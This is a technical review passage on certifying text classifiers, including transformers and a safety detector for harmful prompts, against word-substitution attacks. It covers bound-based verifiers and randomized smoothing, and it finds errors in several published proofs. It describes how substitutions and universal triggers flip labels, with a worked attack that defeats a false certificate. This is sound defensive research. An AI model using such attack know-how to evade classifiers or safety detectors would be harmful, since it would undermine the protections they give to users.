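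The two-coordinate classifier from the previous section shows how this can fail. The original word scores 0.25, and its substitutes lie at distances of 0.22 and 0.36. Moving the vector by ε can lower the score 2a − b − 1.35 by up to 2.24ε, so the label is safe within a radius of 0.11. This radius is exact, but both substitutes lie outside the ball it defines, even though they keep the label. The lowest score is −0.56 in a ball large enough to contain them and −0.15 in the box drawn around the three words. The ball also extends in directions where there are no synonyms.

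The problem is probably worse in real models for the words that matter most. Shi and colleagues identified the most and least sensitive words in each of 100 SST sentences, where the most sensitive word is the one with the smallest radius relative to the length of its vector. On a scale from 0 (neutral) to 2 (very positive or very negative), the most sensitive words had an average sentiment strength of 0.57, compared with 0.01 for the least sensitive. So the balls are small around words like "terrible" and "great", and large around words like "the", which have few synonyms to cover.

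A radius also can't be compared across models, because doubling every word vector and halving it again in the network's first step doubles every radius without changing any prediction. The ratio between two verifiers' radii on the same model and sentences shows which one has the tighter bounds, but not how many more texts become certifiable. If the farthest synonym lies at a distance of 0.36, tripling the radius from 0.05 to 0.15 produces no new certificate.

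Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, acknowledge that a ball in vector space may contain few meaningful words. They suggest combining their verifier with methods that draw boxes around actual words. The combination is natural because a verifier's rules for attention don't depend on where its starting region came from.

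### Tighter bounds for deeper networks

*Fast and precise certification of transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) replaced the pairs of linear functions with zonotopes. A zonotope represents every activation as a fixed number plus multiples of shared unknowns, each between −1 and 1. Activations that depend on the same word contain the same unknowns, so their common part can cancel. Nonlinear operations add a new unknown to account for the approximation error.

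Suppose x = 2 + e and y = 3 − e, where e is an unknown between −1 and 1. Their product is 6 + e − e², which ranges from 4 to 6.25. If the verifier keeps the linear part 6 + e and bounds e² between 0 and 1, it gets a range of 4 to 7. The two planes of CROWN-BaF give 4 to 10, and interval arithmetic gives 2 to 12.

Bonaert and colleagues built DeepT, a verifier that extends zonotopes to ℓ1 and ℓ2 balls. They report average radii 28 times as large as those of the best earlier method.

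*GaLileo* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) focuses on softmax. CROWN-BaF and DeepT break softmax into separate steps, which loses the connection between its inputs. *GaLileo* instead bounds each weight with a single linear function of all the scores, using the fact that a word's weight always rises with its own score and falls with the other words' scores. The lower bound starts at the corner of the box of possible scores where the weight is smallest. Its slope for each score is based on how much the weight changes when only that score changes.

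This formula is not sound as published. In a two-word counterexample, the first word's score lies in [0, 1] and the second's in [−1, 0]. The first word's weight has its minimum, 0.5, when both scores are 0. Raising the first score to 1 adds 0.231, and so does lowering the second to −1, so the formula uses a slope of 0.231 for each. When both scores change, the formula gives a lower bound of 0.96, but the actual weight is 0.88. The two changes together have less effect than the sum of their separate effects, which the published proof does not account for. Unless the software calculates its bounds differently, the resulting radii are not certificates.

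Zhang and colleagues tested transformers with three to twelve layers and vectors of 128 to 512 numbers on SST and Yelp, again with ten sentences per model. They report radii up to 3.24 times those of CROWN-BaF in the text, but the largest ratio in their tables is 2.91, for a six-layer Yelp model. On three-layer SST models, the gain was at most 9%. They also perturbed up to five words at once, choosing the most sensitive words in each sentence. On a three-layer SST model, the average ℓ2 radius fell from 0.149 with two perturbed words to 0.047 with five.

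The same paper reports a rerun of DeepT, which allows a comparison on similar models. The table shows average ℓ2 radii on Yelp for models with vectors of 128 numbers, assuming the separate experiments used the same models.

| Layers | CROWN-BaF | GaLileo | DeepT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.137 | 0.181 | 0.194 |
| 6 | 0.0056 | 0.0081 | 0.088 |
| 12 | – | – | 0.025 |

DeepT's advantage over CROWN-BaF grows from a factor of 1.4 at three layers to about 16 at six. A zonotope version of GaLileo had somewhat smaller ℓ2 radii than DeepT at six layers and larger ones at twelve, but its softmax bounds build on the same relaxation.

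The linear methods still do poorly on deep transformers. On SST, with the same vector size, CROWN-BaF's average certified radius fell from 0.328 at three layers to 0.083 at six and 0.0037 at twelve. The standard version of BERT has twelve layers and vectors of 768 numbers.

The verifier of Liu and colleagues, BuFFeT, improves the planes for products. A product has a second upper plane, l_y·x + uₓ·y − uₓl_y, which is as close to the product on average as the first but fits best at the opposite side of the box. If U₁ and U₂ are the two upper planes, the smaller of them at each point is the better bound. But this minimum has a kink, so a linear verifier can't use it directly. Liu and colleagues write it as

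U₁ − ReLU(U₁ − U₂)

and replace the ReLU with its lower line, which has a slope α between 0 and 1. The result is (1 − α)U₁ + αU₂, a weighted average of the two planes. Any such average of two valid upper bounds is itself valid, so every choice of α is sound. The lower planes work the same way, and CROWN-BaF corresponds to α = 0 throughout.

Averaging the two upper planes can give a tighter bound than either plane alone. Let x lie in [0, 1] and let y = 1 − x, as with the attention weights of two words. The upper planes for the product xy are x and y, and each can reach 1. Their average, given by α = 0.5, is (x + y)/2, which is always 0.5, while the true maximum of xy is 0.25.

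The quick version of BuFFeT uses a simple rule to choose α = 0 or α = 1 for each product. A slower version starts from random values and adjusts every α by gradient descent until the lower bound on the predicted label's lead over the other labels becomes positive. In one Yelp example, CROWN-BaF could not prove the label safe, but the slower version succeeded after about 800 steps.

Liu and colleagues tested transformers with one, two, three and six layers and 512-dimensional vectors, as well as TinyBERT, a compressed four-layer version of BERT. They ran 140 tasks from SST or Yelp on each of ten models, perturbing one word's embedding within an ℓ1 ball. With one layer, BuFFeT and CROWN-BaF performed about equally. With six layers, BuFFeT's quick version certified up to 1.8 times the radius that CROWN-BaF did, and its slower version up to 3.6 times. On TinyBERT, the largest gain was about 2.7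 times.

These results are from the best individual tasks, so typical gains are smaller. The quick version sometimes did worse than CROWN-BaF, and the slower version did worse once. Liu and colleagues compared BuFFeT only with CROWN-BaF. In the rerun by Zhang and colleagues, DeepT's average ℓ1 radius on the six-layer Yelp model was 11 times that of CROWN-BaF. BuFFeT may therefore not have the tightest bounds available, but the models differ too much to be sure.

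TinyBERT is the closest these verifiers have come to a commonly used pretrained transformer. Its results are radii for perturbing a single word and do not include certified accuracy for any synonym table.

### Certificates against actual synonyms

Xu and colleagues report certified accuracy on SST-2, allowing up to six word replacements per sentence from synonym lists built by the method of Jia and colleagues. They computed it with their software library, auto_LiRPA, which derives linear bounds automatically for any network, much as standard libraries derive gradients.

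Linear bounds make it easy to respect a budget. After the backward pass, the lower bound on the score is a constant plus a separate contribution from each word. For every word, the verifier finds the substitute that lowers this bound the most. Let g(i, j) be the lowest total for the first i words after j replacements, cᵢ the contribution of the original word i, and mᵢ the lowest contribution among its substitutes. Then

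g(i, j) = min( g(i − 1, j) + cᵢ, g(i − 1, j − 1) + mᵢ ).

The lower bound is the smallest total for the whole sentence over all j up to the budget d. Because the contributions add up, this is the same as subtracting the d largest reductions. If the bound for the original sentence is 1.0 and the largest possible reductions for its four words are 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, the bound falls to 0.5 with one replacement, 0.2 with two and 0.1 with three. With four it reaches zero, and the certificate fails. Huang and colleagues' simplex would count the reduction of 0.5 twice for a budget of two, so its bound would already reach zero there. The advantage is limited to this last step, because the bounds on the inner layers may still allow more replacements than the budget.

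The transformer was very small, with one layer and vectors of 64 numbers, and it read at most 32 words or word pieces. The table shows certified accuracy in percent for each word budget. The zero-budget column shows clean accuracy.

| Training and verifier | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, intervals | 82.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Ordinary, linear relaxation | 82.0 | 65.0 | 51.2 | 44.5 | 38.7 |
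| Certified, intervals | 78.4 | 76.6 | 76.6 | 76.6 | 76.6 |
| Certified, linear relaxation | 78.5 | 77.4 | 77.4 | 77.4 | 77.4 |

For the ordinarily trained transformer, linear bounds certify 65.0% of the sentences against one word replacement, while interval bounds certify almost none. For an ordinarily trained LSTM, however, linear relaxation certifies no sentences.

After certified training, the two verifiers differ by only 0.8 points, or about 15 of the 1,821 test sentences. The spread between the five training runs was 0.2 to 0.3 points, so the difference is probably real. To save computing time, the version with linear relaxation used intervals for the inner layers and a backward pass only from the output. Most of the gain evidently comes from training the network to suit its verifier, as with the CNNs in the previous section. This training lowers clean accuracy by about 3.5 points.

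The interval scores are the same for every budget from one to six replacements, as expected if the boxes allow every word to change at once. If they do, the 76.6% also holds for an attacker who can replace any number of words with synonyms from the table. The ordinary transformer's scores also level off, falling only from 39.2% with five replacements to 38.7% with six, probably because few SST-2 sentences have more than five words with listed synonyms.

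These are true certified accuracies for a transformer, but for one that is far smaller than BERT and that reads short sentences.

Bonaert and colleagues report the first certificates for transformers on long sequences against synonym attacks, in which each word may be replaced with a synonym. They report a high success rate for *DeepT* on sequences for which checking every variant would have taken 100 to 1,000 times as long. The code published with their paper also covers perturbations within balls around word vectors.

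That comparison also implies that the sequences had far fewer variants than the median film review of Jia and colleagues, which has about 10³¹. A verifier only 1,000 times as fast as checking every variant could not finish verifying a review of that size in a reasonable time. The success rate was also measured on selected sequences, so it is not certified accuracy over a whole test set.

### Replacing words with cluster codes

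*Robust Encodings* (Jones et al., 2020), proposed as a defence against typing errors, offers a deterministic certificate that needs no bounds. It groups words into clusters and replaces every word with the code of its cluster before the text reaches the classifier. If "film", "movie" and "picture" share a code, the classifier receives the same input whichever of them the attacker chooses, so the predicted label can't change.

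Replacing each word with a code for its cluster works with any base model, including BERT or a much larger transformer, and for any number of word substitutions. If every listed substitute shares a cluster with the original word, every text has a certificate and certified accuracy equals clean accuracy. Both then depend only on how accurately the model can classify texts from codes instead of words.

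Giving each cluster of synonyms a single code can greatly reduce accuracy, because the chains of near-synonyms that Jia and colleagues found in their table would put "good" and "bad" into the same cluster. A sentiment classifier can't tell the two words apart if they share a code. Typing errors are easier to handle, because a misspelling usually has no meaning of its own to lose.

Smaller clusters preserve more meaning, but some substitutions then change a word's code. Suppose "good" and "decent" share one code and "passable", "mediocre" and "bad" share another. An attacker can change the code of "decent" by replacing it with "passable". The verifier can still run the classifier on every sequence of codes the attacker can reach. A text with ten such words, each with two possible codes, needs 1,024 runs, and a text with thirty needs about a billion. Cluster codes are therefore suited to short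 texts, or to synonym tables whose chains are short enough to keep positive and negative words in separate clusters.

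## Certificates from randomly altered copies of a text

Randomized smoothing derives its certificates from a base classifier's votes on randomly altered copies of a text. A label's vote share p is the probability that the base classifier gives that label to a random copy. In practice, p has to be estimated from a sample of copies, which introduces a chance of error. The next section covers that error, and this one treats the vote shares as known exactly.

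### Why similar texts get similar votes

Suppose the random procedure replaces each word with a random draw from a fixed set for that word. The set for "film" contains "film", "movie", "picture", "flick" and "feature". The set for "movie" contains the first four of these and "show". The sets share four of their five words, which lets us pair the draws so that both words turn into the same word 80% of the time. In those cases, the base classifier receives identical input and gives the same label. Only the other 20% of draws can produce different labels, so replacing "film" with "movie" changes any label's vote share by at most 20 percentage points.

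The same reasoning works for whole texts. If the random copies of two texts can coincide with probability 1 − q, no vote share differs between them by more than q. At worst the top label loses q and the runner-up gains q, so the top label stays on top if

p(top) − p(second) > 2q.

The value of q depends on the two texts and the random procedure. The argument requires only that the base classifier treat identical copies the same way, so it works even for a language model that the defender can only query over the internet.

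Smoothing also suits models that read characters or pieces of words, because it replaces whole words before the model splits them. Ye and colleagues point out that IBP doesn't suit these models, because it draws its boxes around word vectors. BERT, for example, splits rare words into pieces, and a synonym with more pieces than the original word shifts everything after it.

### Random synonyms

SAFER, the method of Ye and colleagues, gives each word a perturbation set from which the random procedure draws with equal probability. This set is separate from the list of synonyms that the attacker may use. A word's overlap is the share of its perturbation set that also belongs to the perturbation set of a listed synonym, taking the synonym for which this share is smallest. The draws for different words are independent, so the overlaps multiply:

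q = 1 − (overlap of word 1 × overlap of word 2 × … × overlap of word L).

For example, if a text has three replaceable words with overlaps of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.8, the product of the overlaps is 0.684, so q = 0.316 and the lead must exceed 0.632. In a task with two labels, that requires a vote above 81.6%, so a 90% vote (a lead of 0.8) is certified but an 80% vote (a lead of 0.6) is not. If the attacker may replace only two of the three words, only the two smallest overlaps count. Then q falls to 0.28 and the threshold to 78%, so an 80% vote is enough.

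Ye and colleagues prove that nobody who knows only the two highest vote shares can improve on this condition. They construct a base classifier that gives the correct label to the copies that only the original text can produce and the runner-up label to the copies that only the altered text can produce. The attack then lowers the top label's vote share by exactly q. Few real classifiers behave like this, but someone who knows only the vote shares cannot rule it out.

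The product shrinks quickly in long texts. For a hundred words with an overlap of 0.99 each, it is 0.366, so q = 0.63. The required lead is then 1.27, but a unanimous vote leads by only 1. A vote can certify at most 68 replaceable words when each has an overlap of 0.99, and at most six when each has an overlap of 0.9.

Film reviews often have more replaceable words than that, but SAFER still certifies most of these reviews because of how Ye and colleagues build the perturbation sets. They first group words connected by chains of synonyms into clusters. If a cluster has at most K words, the whole cluster is the perturbation set for each of its words. The overlap between these sets is therefore exactly 1, so replacing these words doesn't change the product. Words in larger clusters get their K nearest neighbours within the cluster, and only these words can raise q.

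If all the replaceable words of a review come from small clusters, q is zero and any majority is a certificate. The random copies then identify only the cluster each word belongs to, so smoothing works much like the cluster codes in the previous section. The limit K reduces the main weakness of cluster codes. When a long chain links "good" to "bad", each gets its own nearest neighbours, so the classifier can still tell them apart, but the overlap is below 1.

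Ye and colleagues tested several values of K with a CNN on 1,250 IMDB reviews, allowing the attacker to replace every word that has synonyms. The table shows percentages.

| K | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.47 | 65.58 | 22.89 |
| 50 | 88.48 | 77.32 | 11.16 |
| 100 | 88.09 | 81.16 | 6.93 |
| 250 | 84.83 | 79.98 | 4.85 |
| 1000 | 67.54 | 65.13 | 2.41 |

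With K = 20, many clusters exceed the limit, so many words have imperfect overlaps and many correctly classified reviews have no certificate. Raising K to 100 adds 15.6 points of certified accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by only 0.4 points. With K = 1000, nearly every correctly classified review has a certificate, but the random copies differ so much from the original wording that the classifier mislabels a third of the reviews. The best value of K is less certain than it appears from the table, because K = 100 and K = 250 differ by only about 15 certified reviews.

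The base classifier has to classify altered text, so Ye and colleagues train it on random copies drawn in the same way. For BERT, they train only the top layer this way. Such training is of little use for IBP, but it suits smoothing because smoothing only needs a network that labels most copies correctly and doesn't require tight bounds.

### Hidden words

RanMASK, a method by Zeng and colleagues, needs no synonym table because it hides words instead of replacing them with synonyms. It keeps k randomly chosen words of an h-word text and replaces the rest with BERT's mask token. If this hides every word the attacker changed, the original and altered texts give the same masked copy, whatever the new words are.

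The probability that at least one of d changed words remains visible is

Δ = 1 − C(h − d, k) / C(h, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For a text of 50 words with five kept and five changed, C(45, 5) is 1,221,759 and C(50, 5) is 2,118,760, so Δ = 0.423. By the earlier argument, the attack can lower a vote share by at most 0.423. A label with more than 92.3% of the votes therefore keeps its majority.

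Zeng and colleagues adapted this certificate from a method for images, which hides random pixels, and added a factor β:

p − βΔ > 0.5.

The copies of the original text fall into two groups, those that show at least one of the positions the attacker will change and those that show none. The attack can't affect the second group. The first group makes up a share Δ of all copies, and the base classifier gives the top label to a fraction β of this group. The attack can therefore remove at most βΔ from the top label's vote share. This theorem is correct. Requiring more than half the votes is also valid for any number of labels, although it is stricter than necessary when the other votes are split among several labels.

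β depends on which words the attacker changes, which the defender doesn't know. Zeng and colleagues set β equal to p, which turns the condition into p(1 − Δ) > 0.5. In the example, this lowers the required vote from 92.3% to 86.7%. The table compares the two versions for other budgets in the same text.

| Changed words d | Δ | Vote needed with β = 1 | Vote needed with β = p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 60.0% | 55.6% |
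| 2 | 0.192 | 69.2% | 61.9% |
| 3 | 0.276 | 77.6% | 69.1% |
| 4 | 0.353 | 85.3% | 77.3% |
| 5 | 0.423 | 92.3% | 86.7% |
| 6 | 0.487 | 98.7% | 97.5% |
| 7 | 0.546 | impossible | impossible |

For many vote shares, the shortcut certifies one more changed word. For example, an 80% vote certifies three changed words with β = 1 and four with β = p.

### Why the shortcut is not a proof

To justify the shortcut, Zeng and colleagues drew 200 random sets of positions that an attacker might change, measured β for each set and averaged the results. On both AG News and SST-2, the average was almost identical to p at every masking rate they compared.

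But this would happen with any classifier. Every copy shows the same number of words, so each is equally likely to show a position from a randomly drawn set. Averaging over random sets therefore weights all copies equally and gives p. The experiment confirms this identity but provides no information about the positions an attacker would choose.

A text short enough to check by hand shows what can go wrong. Keeping two of the six words in "A worthwhile film about two sisters" gives 15 possible copies, five of which contain "worthwhile". If the base classifier labels 12 copies positive, including those five, then p = 0.8. For one changed word, Δ = 1/3. The shortcut gives 0.8 − 0.8/3 = 0.533, so it certifies the text against any single replacement.

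The attacker replaces "worthwhile" with a misspelling that makes the base classifier answer "negative" in every copy where it is visible. Five positive votes become negative. The other ten copies still give seven positive votes and three negative ones, so the text is now classified as negative by eight votes to seven, and the certificate was false. Sampling error did not cause this, since the calculation used all 15 copies. With β = 1 the result is 0.8 − 0.333 = 0.467, and the procedure correctly issues no certificate.

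The experiment would give exactly the average in this example. Each copy shows two words, so it counts towards β for two positions, and 24 of these 30 entries are positive, which is again 0.8. For "worthwhile" alone, however, β is 1.

A sound certificate needs the largest β over all sets of positions the attacker could change. The largest value can't be below the average, so p is the lowest, and therefore most optimistic, value it could take. In the 50-word example, the vote the theorem requires is between 86.7% and 92.3%, depending on the classifier and the text. If the attacker changes one word, a defender could measure β for each of the 50 positions and use the largest, but for five changed words there are more than two million sets to measure.

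Zeng and colleagues also write that β is by definition far below 1, but this can't hold for texts with a clear majority. Suppose p = 0.9 and Δ = 0.423. The copies that show none of the changed positions can contribute at most 0.577 to p. The other copies must contribute at least the remaining 0.323, so β is at least 0.323/0.423, or about 0.76, for every possible set of positions.

In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) show how to find the best bound that the vote share alone can support. They certify safety detectors, which flag harmful prompts, and treat the search for the worst possible base classifier as a knapsack problem. Each possible copy takes up space equal to its probability of being generated from the original text, and its value is its probability of being generated from the altered text. The worst classifier gives the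 top label to copies that fill a space of exactly p with the least total value.

With masking, the altered text can't produce any copy that shows an original word the attacker replaced. In the worst case, all of these copies, which have total probability Δ, count toward the vote share p, so the altered text is guaranteed to keep only p − Δ. This is the condition with β = 1. Using a smaller β therefore requires knowing more about the base classifier than its vote share.

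### How much the shortcut matters in practice

Zeng and colleagues found that attacks on text are fragile, and that hiding a few words of an altered text often restores the correct label. This gives them an empirical reason to expect attacks to do less damage than the worst case. If so, some copies that show a changed word would still get the right label. These votes, which the proof ignores, may make false certificates rare. However, the finding concerns copies of the altered text, whereas β describes copies of the original, so it doesn't justify the value p.

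Not all attacks are fragile. *CR-UTP* (Lou, Liang and colleagues, 2024) studies universal triggers, words that push a model towards a wrong label in almost any text. Hiding arbitrary words doesn't help against them, because the attack works whenever a trigger word is visible. Raising the share of hidden words from 30% to 80% lowered the attack's success rate by only about 6 points, from about 96%, while accuracy fell by about 35 points. Attackers often insert these triggers instead of substituting them for existing words, so such attacks fall outside word substitution, but the result shows that a single visible word can be enough to change a label.

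Later work has largely adopted the shortcut. *MaskPure* (2024) sets β to roughly p, following RanMASK, and *RobustMask* (2025) applies the sampling estimate of β to systems that rank documents. The closest thing to a published reservation appears to be in an appendix by Wang and colleagues, who use p in place of a similar factor in their certificate for large language models. They state that this assumes that whether a changed word is visible is independent of the label the base classifier gives. Common attacks violate this assumption because they first look for the words that most influence the label.

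CluCERT, the method of Wang and colleagues, has a more basic problem. Its proof assumes that the result depends only on the visible words, but the method fills each hidden position with a synonym of the hidden word, which requires knowing that word. If the attacker has changed a hidden word, the original and the altered text can give different copies, and the argument about identical copies no longer applies. CluCERT then groups the copies by meaning and counts only the largest group, so the same copy may count for one text and not for the other. Setting the factor to 1 would not fix either step.

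For RanMASK itself, setting β = 1 restores a valid guarantee. Budgets calculated with β = p are estimates of robustness. The stated confidence level doesn't apply to them because it covers only the sampling error in p.

### Budgets that are one word too high

RanMASK's published budgets have a second, simpler error. The procedure raises d from 0 until the condition fails, then returns that value of d, which is one word higher than the largest budget it proved.

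The results of Zeng and colleagues confirm this. They report the median certified budget, which is the largest number of changed words for which at least half the test texts have a certificate. On SST-2, this median is one word with only 20% of the words hidden. A changed word is then visible in about 80% of the copies, so p(1 − Δ) is at most about 0.2, and no vote can reach 0.5. *MaskPure* also reports a median of one word on AG News with 10% of the words hidden, where p(1 − Δ) is at most about 0.1.

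Even if we accept the shortcut, the best medians that Zeng and colleagues report, five words on AG News and two on SST-2, should therefore be four and one. An independent rerun of RanMASK on AG News supports this correction. In *CERT-ED*, Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) found medians of two, four and four words with 80%, 90% and 95% of the words hidden, while Zeng and colleagues report three, five and five. The rerun used a different training schedule and the full test set, but its medians are exactly one word lower at all three rates, which fits the counting error well.

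### Depth and the amount of changed text

IBP's bounds loosen as the network gets deeper, but smoothing's q and Δ are the same for a one-layer network and the largest language model. A bigger model can make certificates easier to obtain if it labels altered copies more reliably, which raises p.

The amount of text that the attacker may change limits smoothing. If each copy shows five words, a unanimous vote can certify against at most six changed words in a 50-word text and 32 in a 250-word text, about an eighth of the text in both cases. If each copy of a long text shows k words, the limit is roughly a fraction 1 − 2^(−1/k) of the text, which approaches half when only one word is visible.

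Hiding more words raises this limit but leaves the classifier with less evidence. On AG News, the clean accuracy of Zeng and colleagues' smoothed classifier fell only from 96.2% with 40% of the words hidden to 91.1% with 90% hidden. On SST-2, it fell from 92.4% with 20% hidden to 81.4% with 80% hidden, and with 90% hidden it was 49.6%, no better than guessing.

Sentiment classification suffers more because sentiment often depends on one or two words. To certify a sentence against a single arbitrary replacement with β = 1, more than half of all copies must both hide the replaced word and receive the right label. If "worthwhile" is the only sign of approval in a sentence, the classifier has no basis for choosing the right label in most copies that hide it.

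Training can tighten IBP's bounds, but it can't change q or Δ, which are fixed once the defender chooses how to alter the text. Smoothing therefore can't certify a text with 69 replaceable words that each have an overlap of 0.99, even if the base classifier is a bag-of-words model simple enough for IBP to bound well.

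## Sample counts, error probability and abstention

The certificates in the previous section need exact vote shares, and calculating those means classifying every possible random copy of a text. SAFER can draw each word from a set of up to 100, so a review with 100 replaceable words can have 10²⁰⁰ copies. RanMASK has fewer, but a 50-word text with five visible words still has 2,118,760. Zeng and colleagues count 1,860,480 copies for a 20-word text with five hidden words, but they count each set of hidden words once for every order in which the words can be picked. There are only 15,504 distinct copies, about three times the 5,000 that they draw per text.

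Smoothing therefore classifies n random copies and estimates the vote shares from this sample. The estimate can be wrong by chance, since a label with a true vote share of 48% still wins more than half the votes in about 31% of samples of 100. The procedure therefore replaces the sampled share with a lower bound, which exceeds the true share with probability at most α.

### Two ways to bound a vote share

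Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a sample average strays from the true average. The probability that a sampled vote share exceeds the true one by t or more is at most exp(−2nt²). Ye and colleagues apply this to every label and divide the failure probability among them. With m labels, the sampled lead of the top label must exceed 2q by more than

2√((ln(1/α) + ln m) / 2n).

For two labels and α = 0.01, this margin is 0.046 at the 5,000 samples they use and 0.33 at 100 samples. The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of n, so halving it from 0.046 to 0.023 takes four times as many samples, or 20,000.

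In the earlier example with three replaceable words, a true vote share above 81.6% was enough for a certificate. The sampled share must exceed 83.9% with 5,000 copies, or 97.9% with 100. If all the replaceable words come from small clusters, any true majority is enough for a certificate, and the sampled share must exceed 52.3% with 5,000 copies, or 66.3% with 100.

Hoeffding's margin is the same for every vote share, although the votes of a nearly unanimous classifier vary much less than those of an evenly split one. RanMASK uses the Clopper-Pearson bound, which accounts for this. If a label receives x of n votes, the bound is the vote probability p at which the label would receive x or more votes with probability α. This is the α-quantile of a beta distribution with parameters x and n − x + 1. When all n votes agree, the probability of that result is pⁿ, so the bound is α^(1/n).

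The table compares the two lower bounds for a single label at α = 0.05.

| Samples | 90% vote, Hoeffding | 90% vote, Clopper-Pearson | Unanimous, Hoeffding | Unanimous, Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.778 | 0.836 | 0.878 | 0.970 |
| 1,000 | 0.861 | 0.883 | 0.961 | 0.997 |
| 5,000 | 0.883 | 0.893 | 0.983 | 0.9994 |

Even a unanimous vote never proves that the true vote share p is 1, which limits what a small sample can certify. For a 50-word text with five visible words, a sound certificate against six changed words requires p to be above 98.7%. A hundred unanimous votes prove only that p is at least 97.0%, so they are too few to certify six changed words, but 237 are enough.

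### Certified, uncertified, abstained or wrong

The usual procedure comes from image classification. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) adds random noise to images and separates prediction from certification.

The prediction step classifies n noisy copies and compares the vote counts of the two most common labels. It calculates the probability that a fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven. If that probability is at most α, the step returns the top label. Otherwise it abstains and returns no label. At α = 0.05, it abstains on a 60–40 split (probability 0.057) but returns the top label on a 61–39 split (0.035). At α = 0.001, the top label needs 67 of 100 votes. The probability that the step returns a label other than the smoothed classifier's true top label is at most α.

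The certification step draws two separate samples. The first, of 100 copies, is used only to guess the top label. The second, of 100,000 copies, gives the lower bound on that label's vote share. If the bound is above 0.5, the step returns the label and a certified radius; otherwise it abstains. The second sample has to be fresh because the winning label probably owes some of its votes in the first to luck, so reusing those copies would overstate its share. RanMASK also uses separate samples, with 1,000 copies for prediction and 5,000 for certification.

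A text can thus have four outcomes. Suppose a positive review has 50 words, each copy shows five of them, and the attacker may change one. A sound certificate then requires a lower bound above 0.6. The table assumes α = 0.05, two labels, 1,000 copies in each step and the same number of votes in both steps.

| Votes for "positive" | Outcome | Counts towards clean accuracy | Counts towards certified accuracy |
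|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | correct label with a certificate (bound 0.675) | yes | yes |
| 580 | correct label without a certificate (bound 0.554) | yes | no |
| 510 | abstention | no | no |
| 300 | wrong label | no | no |

In the last row, the 700 votes for "negative" give the wrong label a certificate, which doesn't count.

RanMASK's prediction step has no abstention test and returns the label with the most votes. It would label the review "positive" with 510 positive votes and "negative" with 490. Its clean accuracy therefore depends partly on chance, because some votes are nearly even. If the label is correct but the lower bound is below 0.5, RanMASK records a certified budget of zero words, whereas the procedure for images would abstain. Ye and colleagues count a review towards certified accuracy only if its lead passes the margin test, so a nearly even vote and a clear vote without a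 certificate both count as failures.

Abstentions need not lower clean accuracy much. On ImageNet, at α = 0.001, Cohen and colleagues found that their classifier abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000, while its accuracy was 65%, 68% and 69% respectively. With 100 copies, most abstentions were on images that the smoothed classifier would have mislabelled anyway. The rates for text may differ, especially for short sentences in which hiding one word splits the vote.

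### What the failure probability covers

The failure probability α applies to each text separately. If none of 1,000 texts is robust, certifying them at α = 0.05 can produce up to 50 false certificates on average. The share of false certificates among those issued can be higher than α. If 900 of the 1,000 texts are not robust and the other 100 all receive certificates, up to 45 of the 145 certificates (31%) may be false.

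The real number is probably much lower, because the chance of a false certificate approaches α only when the true vote share is almost exactly at the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.6 and the true share is 0.55. With 5,000 copies, a certificate requires a sampled share of about 0.61, more than eight standard deviations above the true share. Many texts below the threshold are also robust, since the certificate condition assumes the worst-case base classifier.

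Cohen and colleagues show how to correct a whole test result for false certificates. Let a be the share of N test inputs with a correct label and a certificate. With a probability of at least 1 − ρ, the smoothed classifier's robust accuracy on these inputs is at least

(a − α − √(2α(1 − α) ln(1/ρ) / N) − ln(1/ρ) / 3N) / (1 − α).

The CNN of Ye and colleagues with K = 100 had a certified accuracy of 81.2% on 1,250 reviews at α = 0.01, which this correction reduces to 80.0% at 99% confidence. The correction is larger for Zeng and colleagues, who use 1,000 texts and α = 0.05. Even with a sound certificate condition, a certified accuracy of 50% would guarantee a robust accuracy of only 45.0% in their setting. Claiming at 99% confidence that half the texts are robust would require a certified accuracy of about 55%. With α = 0.001, a certified accuracy of 50% would fall only to 49.5%.

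Lowering α requires relatively few extra samples, because Hoeffding's margin depends on the logarithm of α. For the same margin, lowering α from 0.05 to 0.001 takes 2.3 times as many samples. Lowering it from 0.05 to 0.05/1,000 takes 3.3 times as many, and all the certificates in a test set of 1,000 texts are then correct with a probability of at least 95%.

The guarantee holds for a single run of the procedure. If someone keeps drawing new samples until a certificate appears, the chance of a false one at α = 0.05 can reach 64% after 20 attempts. The failure probability also doesn't account for any error from RanMASK's shortcut of setting β equal to p.

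### From the certificate to the system in use

Even a correct certificate covers only the ideal smoothed classifier, which uses the exact vote shares. The deployed system has to estimate those shares by drawing new copies of each text it receives, including an attacked one. The certificate guarantees that the correct label keeps its lead on the attacked text, but that lead may be tiny.

Suppose the correct label of the 50-word text has a true vote share of 70%, which is just enough to certify two changed words when β = 1. An attack that changes two words can lower the share to 50.8%. A system that draws 1,000 copies and returns the top label, as RanMASK does, then gives the wrong answer about 29% of the time. With an abstention test at α = 0.05, it would be wrong less than 1% of the time but would abstain about 92% of the time. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can force abstentions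 this way.

One suggestion is to certify a minimum lead instead of a bare majority. By Hoeffding's inequality, if the certificate guarantees a share of at least 54.8% on every attacked text, a vote of 1,000 copies gives the wrong label at most 1% of the time. That risk applies to every query, so an attacker who can submit the same text 100 times, with new copies drawn each time, may have up to a 63% chance of getting at least one wrong answer.

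Sampling error also complicates attack tests. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* describes attacks that exploit rounding errors in certified image classifiers, including smoothed ones. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022) reports failing to reproduce the attack on smoothing. It argues that a changed label contradicts a certificate only if the votes on the altered input establish the new label with high confidence. Zeng and colleagues tested attacks with 100 copies per text and no abstention test, so some of their successful attacks may be sampling errors.

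Deterministic verifiers have no failure probability, and in theory the network they verify always gives the same label for the same input. But their proofs assume exact arithmetic, while real networks use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0, because 2²⁴ + 1 has no exact representation. Double precision gives the correct answer, 1. The order of operations also affects the result, and it can vary from run to run on parallel hardware.

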